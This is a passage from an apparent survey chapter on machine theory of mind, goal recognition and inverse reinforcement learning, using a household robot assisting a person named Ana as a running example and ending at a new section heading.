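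ToMnet's input covered the whole maze, including object swaps that the agent missed. It still predicted that the agent would go back to the old location after a distant swap but not after a nearby one. It made much the same predictions even when its training included no swaps. When agents had different ranges of vision, it inferred each agent's range from that agent's past behaviour and adjusted its predictions.

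It is less clear that ToMnet represents beliefs. A network that had learned only that agents respond less to distant changes would make many of the same predictions, and ToMnet did learn a gradual decline with distance instead of a sharp boundary at the edge of the agent's vision. Montes and colleagues point out that nobody specified whether ToMnet's "mental state" numbers stand for beliefs, goals or something else. A person can't look up ToMnet's estimate of where an agent believes the object is, whereas in TomAbd this estimate is an ordinary entry in the belief base.

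Rabinowitz and colleagues addressed this by training another version of ToMnet to report agents' beliefs. They first trained the maze agents to report, at every step, how likely each object was to be at each location. ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from the agents' movements alone. It correctly predicted that agents with a narrower view would report more false beliefs. But the training required the agents' actual reports, which an observer in the real world rarely has. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that the method will scale, both for this reason and because an observer can't predict beliefs about everything. Ana could tell the robot where she thinks her glasses are, but she won't do this for every object in the house at every moment.

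The experiments were also limited in that each maze contained a single agent, which ToMnet observed from outside with a complete view. ToMnet never had to act on its predictions or deal with someone who was reacting to it. A household robot has to do both, and it will often be in another room when Ana learns something new.

Later networks filled some of these gaps. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) reports that ToMnet needs a lot of training data, and describes a successor, ToMnet+, that infers an agent's social network from its past movements and uses this to predict where the agent wants to go, with over 80% accuracy. Montes and colleagues describe a system by Wang and others in which cooperating agents estimate each other's current goals from what they can see locally, so the model of others becomes part of an agent that acts.

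Much of the research has since moved to language models, which learn a great deal about people from text without any training on mazes. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) notes that most studies give a model written stories like Sally's and that their results conflict (see the section on testing). The paper instead examines the model's internal activity for signs that the model tracks who believes what.

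## Recognising another agent's goals from its actions

Several of the methods described so far require Ana's current goals as input. Without these goals, a dependence network can't show where she needs help, and TomAbd can't infer her beliefs from her actions. She rarely announces her goals, so the robot has to infer them from her behaviour, a task called goal recognition.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines a goal recognition problem as a planning domain (the possible actions and their effects), an initial state, a finite set $\mathcal{G}$ of candidate goals, and a sequence $O$ of observed actions. A solution ranks the candidates or gives each one a probability. The main methods differ in how they determine whether a goal explains the observed actions.

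### Matching a plan library

When Ramírez and Geffner wrote *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* in 2010, almost all plan recognition methods relied on a library of known plans. In these methods, a goal explains Ana's actions if the library has a plan for it that includes those actions in the same order, perhaps with other steps in between. A BDI robot already has a plan library, so it can start by assuming that Ana uses the same plans. If she fills the kettle, she may want tea or a hot-water bottle, but if she then takes out a cup, only the plan for tea includes both actions.

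If the plan library doesn't include heating a mug of water in the microwave, the robot will have no explanation when Ana does it. Ramírez and Geffner add that libraries have trouble with joint plans, which serve more than one goal, such as one trip to the kitchen for both tea and tablets.

### Comparing the costs of plans

A planner is a program that constructs plans from a description of the available actions, so nobody has to list the plans in advance. In 2009, Ramírez and Geffner used planners to find the goals for which at least one optimal plan includes the observed actions. This method rules out every goal if Ana takes a slightly roundabout route.

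Their 2010 version calculates two costs for each goal $G$. The first, $c(G,O)$, is the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the second, $c(G,\bar O)$, is the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference between them determines how likely the actions are if the agent has that goal:

$$\Delta = c(G,O) - c(G,\bar O) \qquad\qquad P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}$$

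The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent prefers efficient plans. Bayes' rule then combines the probability of the observations given each goal with that goal's prior probability.

Suppose Ana is crossing a tiled floor and can step forwards or sideways. The kettle is straight ahead, her tablets are ahead and to the left, and the telephone is ahead and to the right. Her first step is forwards, which is on a shortest route to all three. Avoiding that step would add two steps to the route to the kettle and none to the other routes. With $\beta = 1$, the step has a probability of 0.88 if she wants the kettle and 0.5 if she wants the tablets or the telephone. If all three goals were equally likely before she moved, the kettle now has a probability of 0.47 and the others 0.27 each.

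The formula can also identify an agent's goal when the agent takes a detour. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent on a grid takes an indirect route to one of six possible goals. No optimal plan for any goal fits its path, so the 2009 method excludes all six. The new method favours several wrong goals early on, but after the eleventh step it clearly favours the right one.

The probabilities are approximate because the formula uses only the best plan of each kind. If Ana has four equally good ways to make tea and only one fits her actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of 1/2, although 1/4 would be more reasonable.

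The method can also be slow, since it solves two planning problems for every candidate goal. In a puzzle with 20 candidates, an optimal planner took between 20 and 35 minutes. Given at least 30% of the actions, it ranked the true goal among the most likely ones in at least 93% of cases across all six test domains. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took less than a minute for the puzzle, but when given only 10% of the actions, it never ranked the true goal highest.

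### One Q-function for each goal

Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, do most of the computation in advance. They train a Q-function for each candidate goal, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and derive a policy from its Q-values. To recognise a goal, the program measures how far the observed actions are from each policy and picks the goal whose policy is closest. Training takes more computation than running a planner once per goal, but the program can then process each new observation almost instantly.

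They tried three distance measures, including one based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Their printed formula for it can't be quite right, because it adds up $\pi_g \log \pi_g$ over the observed actions, which gives 0 both for an action that is certain under the goal and for one that is impossible. The measure performed well, so the program presumably used a different formula.

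The test set had 210 problems in three simple domains, each with four candidate goals. Given every action, the KL measure always identified the right goal. With only 10% of the actions, its accuracy was between 0.90 and 0.95, compared with 0.44 to 0.72 for Ramírez and Geffner's method.

That comparison makes the older method look worse than it is. Accuracy here includes credit for rejecting wrong goals, so the older method lost accuracy when it returned several tied goals, as it often did. Its list included the true goal in 90% to 100% of cases, compared with 80% to 90% for the KL measure. The action sequences averaged about ten steps, so 10% of a sequence is roughly one action, and a shortlist may be the most sensible answer after so little evidence. A shortlist might well be more useful to a robot that is trying to keep out of Ana's way.

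The KL measure was also sensitive to mistakes by the observed agent. Amado and colleagues inserted two wrong actions into each sequence, followed by two to get back on course. With half the actions visible, the accuracy of the KL measure in the block-stacking domain fell from 1.00 to 0.62. A simpler measure, which adds up the Q-values of the observed actions, still scored 0.95.

### Scheduling around another agent

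Recognising Ana's goal is useful only if it changes what the robot does. The intention schedulers described earlier mostly consider a single agent, so a robot using one would notice that Ana had taken the last clean pan but wouldn't anticipate it. Over several papers, a group of BDI researchers extended these schedulers to predict what other agents will do, gradually reducing the information the schedulers need about those agents in advance.

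*Intention-Aware Multiagent Scheduling* (Dann, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2020) gives the scheduler the other agent's goal-plan trees. The scheduler uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate both agents' next steps, and a table of payoffs sets how much each agent values the other's goals. An ally gets 1 point when either agent achieves a goal. A selfish agent gets nothing when the other agent achieves a goal, and an adversary loses 1 point.

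In one test, two allied agents had six goals each, and one of them chose its steps at random. With its program unchanged, the random agent achieved an average of 3.8 goals when its partner used a search that ignored other agents, and 4.6 when its partner used the new scheduler.

An agent rarely has access to another agent's plans unless the two were built together as a team. Dann, Yao and colleagues (2021) removed the need for those plans in *Multi-Agent Intention Progression with Black-Box Agents*, where the scheduler knows only the other agent's goals. Their example shows the risk of assuming that the other agent uses the same plans as the scheduler. If the robot always does the laundry, then the vacuuming, then the dishes, it would expect Ana to leave the dishes until last too, and would find her at the sink when it wants to make lunch.

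Their solution keeps only the ordering the task requires. The robot has to boil water before pouring it, but it can do the dishes before or after the vacuuming, so it considers both orders when predicting what Ana will do. When two allied agents had 12 goals between them, pairs using this method achieved 11.5 on average, compared with 10.2 for pairs that assumed a fixed order.

This still assumes that Ana's plans contain roughly the same steps as the robot's. Dann, Yao and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption in *Multi-Agent Intention Progression with Reward Machines*. Their scheduler receives a reward machine for the other agent's task and computes which actions would complete that task soonest.

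The researchers tested the new scheduler in a simulated office where two agents each had to deliver coffee and mail, and both failed if they were in the same room at the same time. Pairs using the new scheduler succeeded in 91% to 97% of attempts. Pairs using the 2021 scheduler succeeded in 62% to 73%, even though the researchers had added plans for every position in the office to help it. The 2021 scheduler had no plans for entering an occupied room, so it never simulated the other agent entering one. This is the weakness of simulation discussed in the previous section.

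When both agents really had the same plans, the older method scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons in a crafting game and tied in the other. Knowing an agent's habits therefore helps if that knowledge is correct.

### Inferring goals during the task

All three schedulers are given at least some of the other agent's goals in advance. In *Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression* (2023), Dann and colleagues start instead with a list of possible goals and infer which ones the other agent is pursuing. They adapt the Q-function method to agents that have several goals at once.

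After each observed action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the program calculates a divergence for every candidate goal $g$:

$$d_t(g) = -\log \pi_g(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This is 0 if the action is certain under the goal and grows as the action becomes less likely. It is also a KL divergence, but with the two policies in the opposite order from the earlier formula, which avoids the problem described above.

The program then takes a moving average, so that recent actions count for more:

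$$k_t(g) = \eta\,k_{t-1}(g) + (1-\eta)\,d_t(g) \qquad\qquad D_t(g) = \frac{k_t(g)}{1-\eta^t}$$

The average $k_t$ starts at 0, which would make the first few results too low, and dividing by $1-\eta^t$ corrects this. Dann and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.95, which halves the weight of an action after about 14 further steps. Finally, the program keeps every goal whose average is within $\delta = 2.5$ of the lowest:

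$$G' = \{\,g : D_t(g) \le \min_{g'} D_t(g') + \delta\,\}$$

Suppose an agent may be making an axe, a rope or both. The probabilities of its actions under each goal might be:

| Action | Probability under "axe" | Probability under "rope" | $D_t$ for axe | $D_t$ for rope | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 2.30 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 3.48 | 2.97 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 2.44 | 1.93 |

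After the first action, the score for rope is still within 2.5 of the score for axe, so the program keeps both goals. The second action is so unlikely for an agent making rope that the program drops that goal. The third action fits both goals equally well, and the program adds rope back to the set. The program never rules out a goal permanently, which suits an agent that finishes one goal before starting another.

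In each simulated future of its tree search, the scheduler assumes that the other agent pursues one surviving goal at a time, as described earlier. If no surviving goal is worth pursuing, it simulates random actions. It then picks its own step with the best average result. Recognition took less than a millisecond per decision, while the search took about 4.5 seconds.

Dann and colleagues point out that the inferred goals don't have to be correct. If Ana is about to fill the kettle, the robot should keep away from the tap whether she wants tea or a hot-water bottle.

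### Results in Craft World

The method was tested in Craft World, a grid where two agents collect wood, iron and grass and turn them into tools and other items. For instance, an agent needs iron and a stick to make an axe, and needs an axe to mine a gem. Each item is worth one point. Materials are scarce, so an agent that expects the other to take the last piece of wood can take it first or choose a different item.

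There were ten scenarios, in which the agent under test was selfish, allied or adversarial. It played 500 random tasks in each scenario with each of four partners:

- an ordinary reinforcement learner
- a "blind" scheduler, which ignores other agents
- an "informed" scheduler, a version of the 2022 method that knows the other agent's goals
- a copy of the new scheduler.

On average, the new scheduler scored 0.79 points more than the blind one and 0.20 points less than the informed one. Averaging the published scores by type of scenario gives:

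| Scenarios | Blind | Infers goals | Told goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (own items) | 2.62 | 3.69 | 3.98 |
| Allied (both agents' items) | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.38 |
| Adversarial (own items minus the other's) | 0.96 | 1.66 | 1.74 |

Inferring the goals therefore gave the scheduler most of the benefit of knowing them, especially in the adversarial scenarios.

The new scheduler sometimes beat the informed one. Dann and colleagues report eight such cases in their text, but their tables show nine, three in each of two selfish scenarios and one allied scenario. They suggest that this is because the two schedulers make different assumptions about how their partner behaves. The informed scheduler assumes that its partner plans for all its goals together, while the new one assumes that its partner pursues one goal at a time. The informed scheduler did best in all ten scenarios when its partner was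 the reinforcement learner, which does plan for all its goals together.

This also means the 0.20 points don't measure only the loss from having to infer goals. Dann and colleagues could have measured that loss by giving the new scheduler the true goals and leaving everything else the same.

### When the goal is not on the list

The recogniser keeps the goal that best fits Ana's actions and any others that fit nearly as well, so it always keeps at least one. If Ana's goal isn't on the list, it will still pick the closest listed goal and won't report that none of them fits.

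Three of the selfish scenarios show how much this can lower the new scheduler's score. In the first, the partner was making planks and sticks, both of which were on the list, and the new scheduler averaged 4.25 points. In the second, Dann and colleagues removed sticks and rope from the list but changed nothing else, and the average fell to 3.59. In the third, the partner made only sticks, which were still missing from the list. The new scheduler averaged 3.26, well below the informed scheduler's 4.54 but still above the blind scheduler's 2.61.

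The scheduler probably kept some advantage because planks, which also require wood, were on the list. It could therefore tell that its partner was competing for wood, but not where the partner would take it. A missing goal unrelated to the listed ones would probably do more harm. For example, if the robot's list includes tea and coffee but not watering the plants, the robot may fetch Ana a cup every time she fills a jug.

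### Being watched, and being obstructed

In Craft World, each agent sees everything the other does. Dann and colleagues left partial and noisy observation to later work, although they expect their method to cope because the earlier Q-function method of Amado and colleagues did. That result may not carry over to a household robot, because Amado and colleagues removed observations at random and the gaps in what a household robot sees follow a pattern. The robot may miss everything that happens upstairs, including all the actions that would distinguish one goal from another.

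The 2023 method is also designed for keyhole recognition, in which the observed agent doesn't know that anyone is watching. Two of the four partners in the tests took account of the other agent, and the method still worked. But none of the four tried to mislead it, as an opponent might by walking towards the iron and then turning back for the grass.

An agent that knows about the observer can also make its goal easier to recognise. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström) describes a way to choose plans that help an observer tell the agent's goal from the alternatives. A robot could use this to make its goals clear to Ana, for example by going to the kettle before fetching anything it might need for another task.

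Some evidence suggests that people also benefit when an agent attends to their intentions. In *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested an agent whose tree search used several of its partner's intended steps. In a user study, its success rate was 18.52% higher than a simple baseline's and 5.56% higher than that of an earlier one-step method. People also found it less frustrating to work with.

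A scheduler can also use these predictions to obstruct the other agent. In one adversarial scenario, the reinforcement learner scored 1.57 points against the blind scheduler, 1.25 against the one that inferred its goals and −0.09 against the informed one. The learner behaved predictably, so an opponent that knew its goals could take the materials it needed. In an allied scenario, the learner and the informed scheduler achieved the highest joint score of any pair, so the learner's predictability may have helped. The recogniser works the same way in both scenarios, and only the payoffs determine whether the scheduler helps or obstructs.

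### Newer recognisers

If we infer Ana's goal using Q-functions trained only to reach each goal, we assume that she acts reasonably efficiently. *GRAIL* (2026) instead learns a policy for each candidate goal by imitating examples of agents pursuing it. If Ana always walks clockwise around the table, her examples will include that habit. This approach often matched or beat the Q-function method on optimal, noisy and systematically biased behaviour, particularly when few of the actions were available. However, it requires collecting examples for every candidate goal.

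*Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) samples several paths to each goal in advance and compares the observed path with them. Dynamic time warping aligns sequences that progress at different speeds, so a slow walk to the kitchen can still match a fast one.

*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) calculates probabilities for goals using hierarchical task networks, which break tasks into subtasks much as goal-plan trees do. The method recognised goals better than the existing recogniser for such networks. This is promising for BDI agents, whose plans already have that structure.

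The tests may favour some methods. Ramírez and Geffner, like Amado and colleagues, used planners to generate the behaviour on which they tested their programs, and planners tend to produce some kinds of plan more than others. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) addresses this by generating several plans for each task.

*GRAIL*, the paper on language models and the paper on planner bias all still start from a finite set of candidate goals, and the last also assumes that exactly one of them is correct. A language model could presumably suggest goals that the designer forgot, but having it rank a given list doesn't test that.

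### Why a goal does not reveal a value

Suppose the robot correctly recognises that Ana is making tea. She may be making it because she enjoys it, because she wants to welcome a visitor, or because she likes doing things for herself. If her values affect which goal she chooses but not how she pursues it, then for a goal $g$ and a value $v$:

$$P(O \mid g, v) = P(O \mid g) \quad \text{and therefore} \quad P(v \mid g, O) = P(v \mid g)$$

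Once a robot knows that a person is making tea, watching her make it provides no further evidence about why. Amado and colleagues call the motivation behind an actor's choices "redundant" for goal recognition. That is reasonable if the robot only needs to predict her next step.

Ana's values often affect how she pursues a goal, but recognisers tend to treat this evidence as random error. Suppose the short route to the kitchen takes 6 steps and passes the room where her grandson is asleep, so she takes another route of 10 steps. With $\beta = 1$, Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives this route a probability of only 0.02 if she is going to the kitchen. The robot may conclude that she is going somewhere else, even though the detour is its best evidence that she cares about his sleep. A designer could correct the prediction by adding a cost for noise to the short route, but only after finding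 out that she minds making noise there.

The difference matters when the robot finds no tea left. If Ana has a visitor, she will probably want the robot to offer coffee. If she wanted to make something for herself, she may prefer the robot to tell her what is in the cupboard and leave the rest to her.

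## Learning another agent's values from its choices

If the robot already knows that Ana is going to the kitchen, it can use her detour around her sleeping grandson's room to infer how much she cares about his sleep. Suppose the detour is ten steps, the direct route past his door is six, and each step takes her 1 unit of effort. If she chose well, she values keeping quiet outside his door at 4 units or more.

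Inverse reinforcement learning makes this kind of inference systematic. It looks for a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour.

### From a policy to its rewards

A reinforcement learner starts with a reward function and looks for the best policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed an agent's policy was optimal and asked which reward functions would make it so.

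If the reward depends only on the state, there is an exact answer. The policy $\pi$ is optimal if, in every state $s$ and for every alternative action $a$:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,V^\pi(s') \ \ge\ \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

Here $V^\pi(s')$ is the expected return from state $s'$ onwards. The reward for the current state doesn't appear because it is the same whichever action the agent picks, so it cancels out, as Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

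Suppose Ana can sit in her chair or in the garden and can move between them at any time. She always goes to the garden and stays there. If each moment in the garden is worth $r_g$ and each moment in the chair $r_c$, her return is $r_g/(1-\gamma)$ if she starts in the garden and $r_c + \gamma r_g/(1-\gamma)$ if she starts in the chair. The condition requires the first to be at least as large as the second, which simplifies to $r_g \ge r_c$.

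Her choice of the garden over the chair implies only that the garden's reward is at least as high as the chair's. Rewards of 1 for the garden and 0 for the chair fit, but so do −99 and −100, which would mean that she is miserable in both places. Zero for both fits too. Martin notes in a lecture on the subject that a constant reward explains any policy, because every policy is then optimal.

Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to choose among the many reward functions that fit. They favoured those under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rules out the constant reward, but the criterion is a mathematical convenience, and Ana's actual values may not satisfy it.

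### A chooser who makes mistakes

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), give every reward function a probability instead of picking one. They illustrate why with an agent that keeps returning to one state. The action it takes in that state keeps it there 40% of the time and leads to each of two other states 30% of the time. The agent may like the state it returns to, or it may go back for another chance at reaching one of the others.

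Their method also allows for mistakes. The agent picks an action with a probability that rises with its Q-value under the reward function $R$:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

This is called noisy-rational choice. The constant $\beta$ plays the same role as in Ramírez and Geffner's formula for goal recognition. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best action more reliably. Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities into a probability for each reward function.

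Suppose the robot watches Ana buy coffee three times, and each time she picks a fair-trade brand over a cheaper ordinary one. There are two hypotheses, which the robot considers equally likely at first. Either she prefers the fair-trade coffee by 1 unit, taking its price into account, or she disprefers it by 1 unit. With $\beta = 1$:

| Hypothesis | Chance of each choice | Chance of all three | Probability afterwards |
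|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers it by 1 | 0.731 | 0.391 | 0.953 |
| Disprefers it by 1 | 0.269 | 0.019 | 0.047 |

The probability of each choice is $e^1/(e^1 + e^0) = 0.731$ under the first hypothesis and $e^{-1}/(e^{-1} + e^0) = 0.269$ under the second. Each further purchase of fair-trade coffee multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by about 2.7. One purchase of the ordinary brand divides the odds by the same factor, which would bring the probability of the first hypothesis back down to 0.881.

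The 0.953 depends on the robot's assumptions as well as on Ana's purchases. If the robot assumes $\beta = 0.1$, meaning that she chooses very carelessly, the same three purchases give only 0.574. If it keeps the original $\beta$ but adds a third, equally likely hypothesis that she is indifferent, the probability of the first hypothesis falls to 0.730. The robot also can't learn $\beta$ and the strength of her preference separately, because only their product affects her choices. Someone who cares twice as much but chooses half as carefully buys the same coffee equally often.

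Ana's preference for a product doesn't reveal a value. To tell whether she cares about the farmers or just likes the taste, the robot would have to see her choose between products that taste the same.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, to act on its probabilities, the robot should follow the policy that is optimal for the average reward function. In the example, the average preference for fair-trade coffee is $0.953 - 0.047 = 0.906$, so the robot should buy it. If the two hypotheses were equally likely, the average would be 0 and the robot would treat Ana as indifferent, even though it is sure she has a preference.

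They tested the method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of simulated agent. One had learned a nearly optimal policy by Q-learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the true rewards considerably better than Ng and Russell's. Neither kind of agent chose by the exponential formula, which makes the result more convincing. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), applies a similar idea to whole sequences of actions, and many later methods build on it.

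### Different rewards, the same behaviour

Some ambiguities would remain even if Ana never made a mistake and the robot watched her forever. In a task that never ends, multiplying all her rewards by 10 or adding 5 to each doesn't change which course of action is best. This ambiguity is harmless while the robot serves only Ana, but if it also serves her neighbour, it can't tell from their separate choices which of them cares more.

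Potential-based shaping changes the rewards in a less obvious way. A designer assigns any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose Ana earns 10 for reaching the kitchen from the bedroom, which means going through the hall. Let $\Phi$ be 5 for the hall and 0 for the other rooms, with $\gamma = 0.9$:

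| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom to hall | 0 | $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$ |
| Hall to kitchen | 10 | $10 + 0.9 \times 0 - 5 = 5$ |
| Hall back to bedroom | 0 | $0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 5 = -5$ |

The trip from the bedroom is worth 9 with both the original rewards ($0.9 \times 10$) and the shaped ones ($4.5 + 0.9 \times 5$). Going into the hall and back earns $4.5 - 0.9 \times 5 = 0$, so Ana can't gain reward by walking in circles. In general, when we add up the discounted shaped rewards along a path, each $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels with the $\Phi$ subtracted at the next step. Shaping therefore changes the total only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This change is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

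Someone reading the shaped rewards would conclude that Ana likes being in the hall. A robot that plans with them will still act correctly, provided it recalculates them from where each step leads. Many programs instead store a reward for each action in each state, and these stored rewards can become incorrect when the house changes. If the bedroom door jams, pushing it leaves Ana where she is, but the stored reward for pushing is still 4.5. The robot would then predict that she will keep pushing the door, for a return of $4.5/(1 - 0.9) = 45$, instead of going round through the garden, for a return of 9.

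### A person who picks what she likes least

All these calculations assume that Ana tends to choose what she likes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and must infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

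Any reward function at all can fit, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and produces $\pi$. These are some of the pairs that explain everything Ana does:

- She wants nothing and would behave this way whatever her rewards were.
- She thinks only about the present moment, and whatever she does happens to be what she finds rewarding.
- She wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always picks what she likes least.

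Armstrong and Mindermann construct the last pair by defining a reversed planner, $-p(R) = p(-R)$. When this planner is given the reversed reward function, the two minus signs cancel, so $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$.

We can add such a person to the coffee example. She dislikes the fair-trade coffee by 1 unit but chooses with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta \times \text{utility}}$, so she buys it 73.1% of the time. If all three hypotheses are equally likely at first, then after the three purchases the probability is 0.488 that Ana likes the coffee and chooses sensibly, 0.024 that she dislikes it and chooses sensibly, and 0.488 that she dislikes it and chooses perversely. Further purchases will push the second probability toward zero but will never distinguish between the other two hypotheses.

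Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor can't rule out the perverse explanation, even though it seems needlessly complicated. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Any pair that fits Ana's behaviour must also determine her policy, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. "She wants nothing and does this anyway" adds almost nothing to that description. A realistic account of her forgetfulness, her love for her grandson and her weakness for biscuits would probably be longer, and reversing that account to get the perverse one adds only two minus signs.

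They acknowledge that part of this argument is informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation takes a single character, though inventing it would require already knowing that explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a robot does, some reward function that fits Ana's behaviour makes the robot's loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss. So a robot that makes no assumptions about her rationality can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously.

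People's values may still be knowable. People often agree that someone is acting irrationally, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that they share assumptions that go beyond observed behaviour. For example, hardly anyone would take the idea of the perverse shopper seriously.

Milder errors are more worrying in practice. Suppose Ana has resolved to stop buying biscuits but gives in every time she passes the bakery. A robot that models her as noisily rational allows for random mistakes, but not for the same mistake repeated every time. After 20 purchases, it would favour, by nearly 500 million to one, the hypothesis that she prefers buying biscuits by 1 unit over the hypothesis that she prefers not buying them by 1 unit.

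### What could settle it

A modest assumption about rationality is enough to deal with the perverse shopper. Suppose the robot gives perversity a prior probability of 1% and divides the rest equally between Ana liking and disliking the coffee. After three purchases, the probability that she likes it and chooses sensibly is 0.935. However, the odds between this explanation and the perverse one are still 49.5 to 1, as they were before she bought anything, so the robot favours the sensible explanation over the perverse one only because of its initial assumption.

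Explaining the biscuits requires a more specific assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann describe earlier work that infers a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or discounting the future too steeply near the moment of choice. Such a model could explain why biscuits are never on Ana's shopping list but always in her bag. The designer still has to decide which of the two reflects what she really wants and which reflects a bias.

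Watching someone in varied environments can reduce a different kind of ambiguity. If the bedroom door jams and Ana goes through the garden, the robot can reject the stored rewards under which she would have kept pushing the door. Armstrong and Mindermann report that observing optimal behaviour under every possible set of transitions would remove this kind of ambiguity. Even that would not distinguish the perverse shopper from the sensible one, because they behave identically in every environment.

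The robot could also ask Ana whether she likes the coffee. It would have to assume that she usually answers honestly, because her answer is also behaviour, and someone who always did the opposite of what she wanted might also say the opposite of what she meant. But this is much safer than assuming that everything she buys is good for her. Her answer about the biscuits would also correct the conclusion the robot drew from 20 purchases.

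Asking for an explanation can reveal more. If Ana says she buys the coffee because the farmers get a decent price, her reason suggests how she will choose bananas and chocolate, and the robot can check. People sometimes invent explanations afterwards, so a designer should treat what she says as a hypothesis to test, especially if it is flattering.

### Separating what a value means from how much it counts

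A reward function learned from Ana's shopping may predict what she buys without distinguishing fairness from taste. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), divides the reward into two parts. A *grounding* scores each option on each value, such as how sustainable a car journey is. A *value system* combines these scores using one person's weights. The method assumes that everyone in a group shares the grounding but that their weights differ.

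In the meal robot described earlier, the designer's labels on the plans are a grounding, and the saliences are weights. A BDI agent could therefore keep hand-written labels and learn only the weights from its user's choices.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give an example with two routes. The scores are negative because they represent costs in time and fuel:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
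|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability but takes the less efficient route because it saves so much fuel. A robot that inferred her top priority from this choice alone would get it wrong. The weights also depend on the units, so calling one value "twice as important" as another makes sense only if we say how both are measured. For example, halving the unit of fuel doubles the sustainability scores, so the same driver would then have a sustainability weight of 0.5.

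Learning happens in two stages. In the first, experts compare pairs of journeys on one value at a time. These comparisons are needed because if people always choose the best option, and everyone picks $a$ over $b$ and $c$, nobody learns whether $b$ is better than $c$. The experts must also state how much better one journey is, as a number between 0 and 1.

The housework scheduler described earlier used a formula to turn two scores into the probability of a preference. Here the same formula gives the strength of the preference. The strength matters because the value system adds scores, and knowing only that the highway is more sustainable isn't enough to tell whether the difference makes up for the extra time. A neural network learns a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to scores matching the experts' answers.

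The second stage learns one person's weights with a version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The program starts with initial weights and computes the policy they imply. It then compares how often the policy and the person take each action in each state, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats.

### When two values always point the same way

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In the first, firefighters weigh professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many people as possible whatever the danger). The program learned the grounding from 10,000 comparisons per value and then recovered every firefighter's weights to within 0.002.

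The second simulation used part of Shanghai's road network, with drivers who weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program learned to choose the same routes as every driver, apart from ties. But it didn't always recover the weights:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random route comparisons predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
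| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |

The driver in the second row doesn't care about sustainability, but the program gave it a weight of about 15%. Roads that save fuel also tend to save time, so the program could shift weight between the two values without changing the route. This is the old problem of different rewards producing the same policy, and naming the rewards doesn't solve it. The names may make it worse, because a table entry reading "sustainability, 15%" looks like a finding about the driver. If she bought an electric car, the error might start to affect the predictions.

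The tests were also easier than real observation would be. The program received the exact frequencies of each simulated person's actions, calculated from their true policy, rather than a limited number of observed journeys. The simulated firefighters chose by the same noisy-rational rule that the program assumed. A person with a systematic bias, such as Ana at the bakery, would be a much harder test.

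The method is also limited to agents that choose mainly by their values and consider other needs and goals only to break ties. It works for the drivers because the program has their destination, so their values explain which route they take. This limitation matters a great deal for household robots. A robot that doesn't know where Ana is going may mistake a trip to the post office for a love of walking, so it should recognise her goal before it tries to learn her values from how she pursues it.

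### Value systems of groups

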